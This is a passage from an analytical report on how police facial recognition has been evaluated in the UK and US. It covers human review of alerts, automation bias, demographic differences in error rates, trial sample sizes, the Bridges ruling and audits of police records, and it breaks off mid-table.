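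Fussey and colleagues suggest that boredom may also have encouraged officers to act, because a rare alert offers relief from hours of watching a screen. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing decisions after quiet and busy periods.

Equipment failures shortened the time further and made descriptions less useful. One camera in Leicester Square caught a man's face at the bottom of the picture, so officers could tell the street team only that he was in his twenties with blond hair. It was the week before Christmas, and the square was crowded. In Cardiff, operators could not work out how a suspect had vanished so quickly, because the picture did not show that the suspect was on a bicycle.

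At every briefing in London, officers heard that an alert alone could not confirm anyone's identity, but they also heard exaggerated claims about the software. One officer told the briefing on 28 June 2018 that it was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". That day officers stopped four people after alerts, and all four matches were wrong. Such claims became less common in later trials, and the officers who operated the system had more realistic views.

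Operators in South Wales received little training. An engineer from NEC taught the first operators in sessions of about three hours. Davies and colleagues report that after the Champions League final, new operators received only brief instructions from somebody who had used the system before. In a survey after the final, every operator who replied felt confident about using the system again, although operators had accepted only 3% of its alerts.

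### How similarity scores affect officers

Davies and colleagues found that operators in Cardiff were more likely to accept an alert as its similarity score rose. They found no clear link at the Champions League final, where operators accepted so few alerts, but did find one at the rugby internationals that followed.

Operators may have been right to accept high-scoring alerts more often. Matches with higher scores are more often correct, so a careful operator who never looked at the score would show the same pattern. But the observers saw signs that the score itself influenced operators. South Wales Police had trained operators to ignore the scores, yet operators often read them aloud, especially high ones. In several cases in London, a high score made officers more inclined to stop someone. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by hiding the score from some operators and comparing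 their decisions with those of the rest.

Higher acceptance did not necessarily mean operators had become good at spotting errors. For the Six Nations matches in early 2018, South Wales Police introduced logbooks with a column for what happened after an alert. Operators accepted 22 alerts. Street teams confirmed five of the matches and found seven to be wrong, and the other ten had unclear or missing outcomes. Officers were right in 42% of the 12 stops with a known result, compared with 36% in London. The 95% confidence interval for the Cardiff figure is about 15% to 72%, so the two forces' true rates may have differed considerably.

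Fussey and colleagues argue that police should call the technology "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition. Officers choose the watchlist, the threshold and the camera positions, and decide which alerts to act on. The software also affects their judgement, because it picks out the faces they consider and presents each one as a possible suspect.

"Assisted" fairly describes how officers and the software divide the work, but it would be misleading as a reassurance, because most of the stops officers made in the London trials were mistaken.

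### Experiments with suggested matches

Watching an officer accept an alert does not show what the officer would have decided without it. Psychologists can test this by asking people whether two faces match and giving them a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) report in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* that, even without software, the average person gets 10–30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong. Individuals range from almost perfect to barely better than guessing.

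*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 60% of face pairs correctly and 20% wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even if the researchers had told them to ignore it. This tendency to follow a machine's suggestion is called automation bias. Later researchers found a similar effect when the suggestion came from another person, so a street officer who hears that the control room has accepted a match may also be influenced.

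Other researchers then tested people using the output of a real facial recognition system. People were more accurate with the system's suggestions than without them, but still less accurate than the system alone, because they missed its errors and overturned some of its correct answers.

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) made the task more like identity checking by using face pairs, only 10% of which showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only the software's verdict, but with the verdict alone they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The software was right every time, and no participant equalled its accuracy. An alert without a score also gives only a verdict, so hiding the scores from police operators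 might not make them more sceptical.

Hua and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure. Their 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces, half of them matches, after seeing each pair for two, five or ten seconds. They gave a first answer, saw the software's result and then gave a final answer. They knew the software would be right 92.3% of the time.

Following the software raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They switched to its answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong, and they switched most readily when their first answer had been a guess. At least three-fifths of their remaining mistakes were on pairs the software had judged correctly.

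Participants relied on the software more when they had less time, changing their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second view and 14.8% after ten seconds. On the pairs that the software got wrong, seeing its result reduced their accuracy by 44% in relative terms after two seconds and by 31% after ten. The difference between 44% and 31% could be due to chance, because the software made only two errors in each condition.

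These participants were members of the public looking at a balanced set of faces. An officer sees only pairs that the software has flagged as similar, so the value of following its alerts depends on how often they are correct.

### When the errors are look-alikes

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied the kind of error that reaches an officer. They took false matches from four commercial algorithms and grouped them by how strict a threshold each would pass. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged nine false matches and three true ones from one algorithm, without knowing what the software had decided. All the photographs were high quality, and the reviewers had no time limit.

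Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the group with the most lenient threshold and 21% in the group with the strictest. A strict threshold removes the obvious errors and leaves pairs of faces that also look alike to people. In the strictest group, the share of false matches that reviewers accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms that were similarly accurate on their own. A force choosing between two suppliers could therefore test how well its officers catch each system's mistakes.

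Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human review less effective, but this is not a reason to lower the threshold. Moving from one false match per 1,000 comparisons to one per 100,000 removes 99% of false matches. Even if reviewers then accept 21% of the remaining false matches instead of 8.5%, the number that get past both the software and the reviewer falls about 40-fold.

The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. This probably overstates how often an officer would reject one, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring true matches that passed the strictest threshold and showed three false pairs for every true one. But rejecting correct matches matters more as the software improves. The table applies the strictest group's rates to 1,000 alerts, first using about the share that police confirmed in London in 2018–19, then about the share that appears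 correct in the force's recent figures.

| Correct alerts out of 1,000 | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 632 of 800 | 66 |
| 990 | 8 of 10 | 327 |

In the first case, the human check prevents hundreds of mistaken stops and loses a modest number of correct matches. In the second, it prevents eight mistaken stops and loses 327 correct matches. A force might still accept that loss to protect innocent people, but it should know how large the loss is.

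### Trained reviewers and combined judgements

Specialist training helps people compare faces, though experience may not. According to Hua and colleagues, facial examiners, who are extensively trained in comparing faces, reliably outperform novices, while other professionals who compare faces at work can be no better than novices. The Metropolitan Police had some "super-recognisers" at its trials, officers it judged unusually good at matching faces, but it mainly used them on the street rather than in the control room.

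Another approach is to have the person and the software rate each pair of faces separately, then average the two ratings. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, using existing ratings of 84 pairs from 73 people, including students and forensic examiners. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true match gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect reviewer scores 1.

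The software alone had an AUC of 0.947. Averaging its ratings with each person's raised the mean AUC to 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the software alone. The researchers then averaged the ratings only if the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the software's, and otherwise used the software's rating. The mean rose to 0.969, and no result fell below 0.947. People who are somewhat less accurate than the software can still improve its ratings if they make different mistakes, but those who are much less accurate usually make them worse.

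Phillips and colleagues chose the 0.092 limit because it worked best on the same data, so the improvement may be slightly overstated. In a second test, with 184 people and different software, the best limit was 0.188. A force would have to find its own limit by testing its officers. It might also gain less from averaging in live use, where the software has already discarded the low-scoring faces. Even so, asking officers for a judgement before they see the score would take little effort, and it would give evaluators an opinion that the score had not influenced.

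### What to log

Evaluators can measure how officers check alerts only if the officers record their decisions. At the autumn rugby internationals in Cardiff, 20 of 91 alerts had no entry in the logbooks and another seven had no result. Davies and colleagues report that some operators explained their decisions in detail while others wrote nothing. After the force introduced new logbooks, only four of 48 alerts at the Six Nations matches lacked a decision.

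A useful log would include:

| Entry | What an evaluator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The control room's decision and the street team's, recorded separately | Who overruled whom, and who was right |
| The times of the alert, each decision and any stop | Whether officers acted before deciding, and whether faster decisions were worse |
| The score, and whether the officer saw it before deciding | Whether the number swayed the decision |
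| The reason for accepting or rejecting the match | Which reasons, such as an age difference, are reliable |
| The result of any identity check | How often officers stopped the right person |

Evaluators reviewing the log also need a way to find correct matches that officers rejected. A trained examiner could review a random sample of the rejected image pairs, mixed with accepted ones so that the examiner doesn't know what the officers decided. This would avoid stopping people to check their identity after officers had decided not to act on the alert. The examiner would still be judging by eye, but in a trial seeded with volunteers, evaluators would know the volunteers' identities for certain.

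The review would have to happen quickly, because in the London trials the force deleted its records of rejected alerts within 30 days. If the examiner found no correct matches in a sample of 100 rejected alerts, and made no errors, the force could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of its rejections were mistakes.

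## Measuring differences between demographic groups

An overall accuracy figure averages across everyone the cameras saw, so it can hide large differences between groups. Evaluators look for these differences by calculating each error rate separately for Black and white people, men and women, or younger and older people. Dividing the volunteers this way leaves few people in each group, so these comparisons are less certain than the overall figures.

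### Three kinds of inequality

People use the word "bias" for three problems that harm different people.

A group with a higher FPIR has more false alerts, so police are more likely to stop innocent people from that group. The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false alert may also harm the person on the watchlist by wrongly recording them as present. In a retrospective search, a wrong match mainly affects people whose photographs are in the database. Liberty Investigates reports that police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away, which he had never visited, after software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

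Police find a larger share of the wanted people in a group with a higher TPIR, so two people wanted for the same offence could walk past the same van with different chances of arrest. Watchlists also include missing people, who get less protection if their group has a lower TPIR. The same gap can therefore disadvantage the group with the higher TPIR when police are looking for suspects, and the group with the lower TPIR when they are looking for missing people.

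Unequal exposure comes from police decisions about whom to put on watchlists and where to put the cameras. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 50,000 passers-by in every group. Someone who passes police cameras 50 times a year has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert that year, while someone who passes five times has a 1 in 10,000 chance. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that the choice of location for live recognition can harm marginalised communities even if the software is unbiased.

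A test of the software cannot detect unequal exposure, so a force has to examine its own watchlists and locations. Essex Police does not routinely collect demographic data about its watchlists because it selects people using crime data and intelligence rather than personal characteristics. But a list drawn up without regard to ethnicity can still contain far more people from one group than another.

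### NEC's software

Mansfield counted how many volunteers in each ethnic group set off at least one false alert in the 2023 test of NEC's software:

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all walks | 26% | 29% | 45% |

At a threshold of 0.56, two-thirds of the people wrongly flagged were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. The difference was statistically significant, which by convention means that the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really had the same rate of wrong flags, was below 5%. At 0.60, the software's default, Mansfield found no significant difference.

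The results at 0.60 still give some reason for concern. With the more permissive face-detection settings, the software wrongly flagged four Asian volunteers, three Black volunteers and no white ones. If false alerts were equally likely on every walk, there would be about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven people flagged was white. This calculation deserves less weight than a planned test because it uses a comparison chosen after seeing the results. But the higher threshold may have left a difference between groups while making false alerts too rare to measure it.

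The mix of people on the watchlist also affects who gets false alerts, because software tends to confuse people who look alike. Mansfield estimated this effect by counting false matches separately for each ethnic group and sex on the watchlist, then scaling each count to the number of images of that group on a more typical list. He used still photographs because they had produced a pattern of errors similar to that of the street video.

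For a watchlist of 10,000 people based on the Metropolitan Police's arrests, the estimated false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a threshold of 0.56 was about 1 in 1,000 for Black women, Black men and Asian men. It was 1 in 5,800 for white men and below 1 in 10,000 for white and Asian women. For a watchlist of 1,000 based on arrests in South Wales, the estimated rate was below 1 in 30,000 for every group. A force could run the same calculation on its own watchlist before a deployment.

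Differences in the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at a threshold of 0.60 were harder to interpret. The software recognised Black women on 83% of walks and everyone else on 90%, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points, so the software may have been missing Black women much more often.

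The TPIR differed significantly by age. It was 84% for people under 21 and 93% for those over 42. But most of the youngest volunteers were police cadets who came on 16 July, the most crowded day. On that day, the software recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people hid the shorter volunteers from the camera. The test cannot fully separate the effects of age, height and crowding. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having people from every group attend each day.

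### The national database

The largest differences came from Cognitec's software, which police use to search the Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory measured these false positive rates in searches where the right person was absent:

| Group | FPIR |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
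| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The false match rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. An evaluator who looked only at ethnicity, or only at sex, would have missed how heavily the errors fell on Black women. Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women. The exact ratio is uncertain because the white groups had so few errors (0.04% is about one false match). The gap is not in doubt, though, because the Black volunteers had dozens of false matches.

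Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the difference in false matches between groups by eliminating false matches, but it introduced a difference in how often the software found the right person. It did so in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The Home Office said that false matches were more likely for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances" and that a trained user and an investigator check every result. It asked the police inspectorate for an inspection, and the police reissued their training and guidance. Officers' checks may catch many errors, but the laboratory did not test them, so its results cannot show whether officers reject wrong matches equally well for every group.

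Cognitec, the software's supplier, responded that later versions had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police were using version 5.5, while the current version was 5.9. Even if Cognitec is right, its improvements did not help people whose faces police were searching with the old version.

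The Home Office has bought Idemia's software as a replacement. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

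This is a much better result than Cognitec's, but the test used good photographs and a database of 180,000 images, compared with about 19 million in the national one. The test produced no false matches in about 3,900 searches, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. If false matches grew in proportion to the size of the database, that upper limit would be about 8% in national use. The real rate could be far lower, but the test cannot establish that it would be low, or equal across demographic groups, in a database of that size.

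### Corsight's software

The National Physical Laboratory published results for six combinations of ethnicity and sex in its 2026 test of Corsight's live system. All these rates come from the watchlist of 180,000 images:

| Group | Volunteers | TPIR at 55 | FPIR at 55 | TPIR at 40 | FPIR at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 89.2% | 0% | 95.3% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 45 | 92.4% | 0.22% | 96.0% | 2.00% |
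| Black women | 60 | 87.8% | 0.83% | 96.4% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 51 | 94.3% | 0.20% | 98.6% | 3.14% |
| White women | 82 | 88.8% | 0% | 94.2% | 0.24% |
| White men | 86 | 86.5% | 0% | 94.1% | 0.35% |

At Essex Police's threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men most often and white men least often. The laboratory judged that the differences in TPIR and FPIR were not statistically significant at that setting. The FPIR differences became significant at thresholds of 50 and below, with Black women most affected.

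A force cannot rely on the threshold to remove differences in both TPIR and FPIR. Lowering it from 55 to 40 narrowed the TPIR gap between Black and white men from 7.8 percentage points to 4.5, but widened the FPIR gap between Black and white women from 0.83 points to 10. A shorter watchlist lowers the false alert rate for every group, but does not spread the remaining errors more equally among them.

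The laboratory allows for this by asking whether a significant difference has consequences in practice. With a list of 1,800 images and a threshold of 50, it estimates that the software would wrongly flag about 1 in 3,700 Black women. It classes this as equitable because the rate is below the College of Policing's guideline of 1 in 1,000. The guideline limits how often people in the worst-affected group are wrongly flagged, but not how unequal the groups can be. A system could therefore wrongly flag 1 in 1,100 Black women and hardly any white women, and still count as equitable.

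The Cambridge trial in Chelmsford found differences in the same direction. According to Jennings, the software correctly identified about ten more Black people than white people for every 100 of each who passed. It also correctly identified men more often than women. The researchers judged the racial difference statistically significant, and one of them, Matt Bland, told Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that it "warrants further investigation".

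Four of the six false positives in the trial involved Black people. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers' comparison with the full sample, in which 536 of 2,251 observations (23.8%) were of Black participants. They wrote that the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

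That caution is reasonable. If each false positive had a 23.8% chance of involving a Black person, at least four of the six would do so about 3% of the time. But this assumes the six errors were independent. If two of the four had come from the same person, counting that person once would raise the probability to about 9%.

Jennings reports the Cambridge result as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification". Essex Police tells the public that neither study found evidence of the algorithm disproportionately misidentifying people. The researchers' wording doesn't support either statement. The force could accurately have said that false positives were rare and there was weak evidence they affected Black people more often.

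Corsight has since changed its algorithm and told the force that it has reduced the disparity in correct identifications. The new version could have done this by recognising more white people or fewer Black people, so a retest should report the rate for each group as well as the gap.

### Why the studies disagreed on significance

One Essex Police study found a significant difference in TPIR between demographic groups, and another did not. Both results could be right, because significance depends on the number of people tested, how much their results varied and which groups the researchers compared, as well as the size of the gap.

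At a threshold of 55, the laboratory measured a true positive identification rate of 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for white volunteers, a gap of 3.2 points. At a threshold of 40, the rates were 97.4% and 94.2%, the same gap. Differences between ethnic groups were statistically significant at 40 but not at 55, largely because individual results varied less at the lower threshold.

The p-value also depends on which groups are compared. The laboratory tested for differences across all six combinations of ethnicity and sex at a threshold of 55 and got a p-value of 0.15. Comparing only Black men with white men gives a gap of 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.0025.

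Six groups form 15 possible pairs, and the widest gap among them will often look impressive by chance. A common correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.04 here. If we assume that results were equally spread out in every group, the corrected value is about 0.2. The same gap can therefore be statistically significant at the 0.05 level under one defensible method but not under another. Evaluators should choose the comparisons and method before they see the results.

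The conditions in Chelmsford may also have made a similar difference easier to see. When software recognises nearly everyone, recognition rates can't differ much between groups. Suppose similarity scores follow a bell curve, and one group's scores are higher by just enough to raise TPIR from 87.6% to 90.8%, as in the laboratory. If the average TPIR were 50%, the same shift would produce a gap of about seven points. This is close to the ten-point gap in Chelmsford, where the software recognised about half the people on the watchlist.

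Some of the gap the laboratory measured may have come from the conditions rather than the software. More Black volunteers came on 28 July than on any other date, and Corsight's software had its highest TPIR that day. Comparing the groups within each day would help remove this effect.

The Cambridge team made about 12 observations of each actor. Treating one person's walks as independent would make differences between groups appear statistically significant too often. The laboratory avoided this problem by calculating a rate for each volunteer before comparing groups.

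Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that Corsight's 2025 software recognised Black men more often than white men. The size of the gap on the street is much less certain.

### How many volunteers a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many people a trial needs. Suppose the true TPIR is 94% for one group and 86% for another, close to Corsight's results for Black and white men. If each volunteer walks past once, the number needed in each group is approximately:

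*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 0.94 and 0.86, the formula gives 217 people per group.

Repeated walks reduce the number, but only up to a point. In the Corsight test, volunteers' personal recognition rates had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points within each group. The table uses that figure for the rows with ten walks:

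| Gap to detect | Walks per volunteer | Volunteers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 94% against 86% | 1 | 217 |
| 94% against 86% | 10 | About 80 |
| 94% against 86%, as one of 15 comparisons | 10 | About 145 |
| A gap of four points | 10 | About 320 |
| 54% against 46% | 1 | About 610 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people. Detecting an eight-point gap also requires more people when the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is near 50%, because chance variation is greatest there.

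The laboratory sample included 51 Black men and 86 white men. Even if this had been the only planned comparison, a test of that size would have had roughly a 30% chance of missing an eight-point gap.

A result that is not statistically significant therefore does not show that there is no difference between groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Black and white volunteers at a threshold of 55 runs from one point in white people's favour to about seven points in Black people's favour. The laboratory's data are consistent with no difference, but also with a difference that a police force ought to take seriously.

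An equivalence test is a better way to show that two groups are treated alike. Evaluators decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. With a limit of five points, this comparison would fail because its interval extends beyond the limit. A larger trial might produce a narrower interval that passes.

Under the laboratory's criteria, a system normally passes if the test finds no significant difference, so a small test is easier to pass than a large one. Essex Police has a similar rule that its threshold should ordinarily be at or above the value "where no FRT System bias is detected". A force that tested very few people could satisfy that rule at almost any threshold.

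### Comparing rare false alerts

False alerts are much harder to compare between groups than missed matches because a trial may produce only a handful. The National Physical Laboratory recorded seven at Corsight's threshold of 55, involving an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The published group averages imply that the woman set off five of them. Without her, Black women's false positive identification rate (FPIR) would have been zero instead of the highest of the six groups.

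On the street, with shorter watchlists, comparing groups requires scanning far more people. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 in 6,000 people in one group and 1 in 3,000 in another. An evaluator would need about 141,000 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1 in 57,000 and 2 in 57,000, the evaluator would need about 1.3 million from each. Jennings reports that Essex Police had scanned about 2.6 million faces and recorded four false alerts by February 2026, which is far too few alerts to compare ethnic groups.

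Tests with a very long watchlist or a low threshold are useful evidence even if police never use those settings, because they produce more errors to compare. In the Corsight test, Black volunteers had the highest FPIR at every threshold from 40 to 60. The difference was clear at 40 and in the same direction at 55, so it is unlikely to disappear at higher thresholds, where there are too few errors to test for it.

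Reports should also give both the ratio between two groups' error rates, which shows how unequally the errors fall, and the difference, which shows how many extra people they affect. The American benchmark results that Corsight supplied to Essex Police gave false match rates of 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women. The force quoted the difference of 0.0006 as evidence of fairness, but the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women.

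London's recent false alerts look more unequal. The BBC reported that eight of the ten in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 annual report involved Black people. The likelihood of this happening by chance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 30% and every group had the same FPIR, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about once in 600 sets of ten. The probability reaches 5% only if nearly half of the people scanned were Black.

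*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* quotes the force's claim that its algorithm has settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performances". The claim agrees with Mansfield's conclusion about the 0.60 threshold, but his test had too few false alerts at that setting to rule out a substantial difference between groups. The claim is therefore a weak response to the pattern in the annual report.

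Chance is unlikely to explain the eight out of ten, unless the crowds differed greatly from London's population as a whole. The software may make more errors with Black faces, or the watchlists may contain more Black people for passers-by to resemble. The force could investigate by running photographs of a balanced group of volunteers against its real watchlists, as Mansfield's method allows. Because it would know each volunteer's ethnicity, it could estimate the false alert rate for each ethnic group without recording the ethnicity of everyone in the street.

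### What the law requires a force to find out

The Court of Appeal considered these problems in *Bridges v South Wales Police* in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition on a shopping street and at a protest. The court ruled this unlawful, partly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

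The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The force had broken the law because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, either through its own checks or through independent verification. The judges did not find that the software was biased.

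South Wales Police had relied partly on officers reviewing each alert, but the court held that this did not fulfil the duty. It also held that the supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from making its own enquiries. The force had examined the sex and ethnicity of people who triggered alerts, but the system had deleted the other scans. The force therefore did not know how many people from each group had been scanned and could not calculate each group's error rate.

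The ruling helps explain why police commissioned Mansfield's test, which used volunteers whose sex and ethnicity the evaluators knew. The ruling also makes a supplier's test results a poor substitute for the force's own enquiries, particularly if the tests covered another task or another company's software. Essex Police came closer to meeting the court's standard by commissioning two studies of the software it was using.

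Essex Police now plans to review its alerts, stops and outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. It says that an analysis of its past deployments found no disparity after an alert. But that analysis only covers people the software has already flagged, so it cannot show whether the software misses one group more often or whether police put that group on watchlists more often. The ICO recommends that every force routinely test for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by the make-up of watchlists, according to Biometric Update. Essex Police would have to start recording the demographics of its watchlists to follow that recommendation.

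## Judging performance from police records when no trial was run

No American police force appears to have published an independent field trial of facial recognition like those in London and Chelmsford, which had verified outcomes. Forces in the United States have used the technology since 2001, but outsiders know about its performance there mostly from police logs, audits and court cases. The closest American equivalents to the British trials are two airport tests from 2002.

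### Early live tests

In the summer of 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, connected face-matching software to 36 cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, obtained the operators' logs under the state's open-records law and described them in *Drawing a Blank* (2002). Over four days in July, the operators recorded 14 possible matches, all wrong, including some that paired a man with a woman. The police stopped actively using the system that August and abandoned it in 2003, having made no arrests with it.

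All 14 alerts were wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of zero to about 23%, so the system was performing badly even allowing for chance. The logs do not include a count of missed matches.

The airports in Palm Beach and Boston could count misses because they put photographs of their own employees in the database and had them walk past the cameras. The ACLU obtained both sets of results:

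| Airport | Volunteers | Times recognised | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach, over four weeks | 15 | 455 of 958 | 47% |
| Boston Logan, over about three months | 40 | 153 of 249 | 61% |

These were seeded trials, although the airports ran them rather than outside researchers. The 50.7% from Chelmsford in 2025 falls between the two airport results, but the false alarm figures suggest that the technology has improved over those 23 years. Palm Beach had two or three false alarms an hour with a database of about 250 photographs, while the Chelmsford researchers counted six misidentifications in their whole trial, with a much longer watchlist.

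### Later pilots and required reporting

Orlando came close to running a similar test when it tried Amazon's Rekognition software on live video from a few cameras, using photographs of police officers who had volunteered. *Orlando Weekly* reported that the city ended the pilot in July 2019 after 15 months of equipment and bandwidth problems. The pilot never got far enough to produce an accuracy figure.

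The best-known figure for how often Detroit's facial recognition software is wrong is an estimate by the city's police chief, James Craig. He told a public meeting in June 2020 that if officers used the software by itself, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". Craig was arguing that detectives had to investigate every result, and he had not measured an error rate. The figure also depends heavily on what one counts. If every search returned 25 candidates, including the right person, 96% of the candidates would still be wrong.

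Detroit's published search counts are more reliable, but they measure use rather than accuracy. Police there ran nine searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The city had faced lawsuits over three misidentifications. Robert Williams, whom police arrested in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, brought one of them. His 2024 settlement bars officers from putting someone in a photo line-up based solely on a facial recognition result. It also requires the force to audit its cases back to 2017, which may eventually provide more evidence about errors than the search counts do.

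From 2022, New Orleans required its police to report individual facial recognition searches to the city council. *Politico* analysed about a year of these reports and found 19 requests, of which 15 went ahead. Nine of those searches produced no match and six produced a match, but three of the six matches were wrong. The searches led to one arrest. Few American forces publish results like these, but six matches are too few to give a precise error rate. The 95% confidence interval for the share that were wrong runs from 12% to 88%.

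The reports also left out most of the facial recognition that New Orleans police were using. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts since early 2023, contributing to at least 34 arrests. None of those cases appeared in the reports to the council. An auditor who relied on the reports would have concluded that police rarely used facial recognition and that it had led to one arrest.

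### New York's 26,000 searches

The New York Police Department (NYPD) searches on a much larger scale. Its Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to *Biometrics* (2026), in which the software supplier CaraComp summarizes an audit by the city's Department of Investigation. The NYPD has said the section received 9,850 requests in 2019 and found possible matches for 2,510 of them, about a quarter.

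The department's rules require a colleague to review each match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. CaraComp reports that about a third of searches by a separate unit, the Intelligence Division, had no supervisor review. This is a serious failure to follow the rules, but it doesn't show how often the matches were wrong. The unreviewed matches may have been as accurate as the others, and an auditor often can't tell whether a supervisor skipped a review or didn't record it.

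The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* reports a milder overall verdict. In findings published on 17 November 2026, the auditors concluded that the NYPD largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

Earlier auditors had less information. In 2022, the New York Police Department's inspector general, OIG-NYPD, examined the department's surveillance policies. The policies contained so little detail about how police used the tools and handled the data that nobody could audit the process, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*.

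Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) announced the release of thousands of internal NYPD records after a five-year lawsuit. According to CounterVortex's *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, the records show that the department stopped tracking the accuracy of its facial recognition in 2015 after finding that error rates were too high. If so, the police gave up a way to check whether the software later improved.

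The arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 shows how a gap in the records can hide an error. Police were looking for a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who had exposed himself in Manhattan, but Williams is 6 feet 2 inches. The Chief reports that he spent two days in custody and that prosecutors pursued the case even after his lawyers offered evidence that he had been elsewhere.

The Legal Aid Society, which represented the man, describes the searches in *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). One police unit searched for his face and found no match. A second unit found a match hours later, and the case file credited the wrong unit. An auditor who read only the first unit's log would have seen a harmless search with no match.

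### British retrospective searches

The Cardiff evaluation of 2017–18 also used South Wales Police's own records to assess retrospective searches. The force handled 1,524 requests with the newer algorithm. Operators confirmed a match in 22% of cases, and 68% of the images were too poor to analyse. If both percentages refer to all 1,524 requests, operators confirmed a match for about two-thirds of the usable images.

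A detective who submits a CCTV still would care most about the 22% figure, because it accounts for the risk that the picture is useless. The two-thirds figure is closer to a measure of the software. Neither figure is a true positive identification rate (TPIR), because the researchers didn't know how many of the people pictured were in the custody database, and operators confirmed matches only by eye.

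National use has since grown. Police ran about 250,000 searches in 2024 and, according to HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, 291,341 in the year to 31 March 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the same supplier's summary of the inspection, reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match.

The 74% sounds like a success rate, but a search that returns only strangers also counts towards it. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the database's Cognitec software give an idea of how much this could matter. Let *m* be the share of searches in which the right person is in the database, and *R* the share that return somebody. Then:

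*R* = *m* × TPIR + (1 − *m*) × FPIR

| Cognitec threshold | Searches with the right person in the database | Searches that return only strangers |
|---|---|---|
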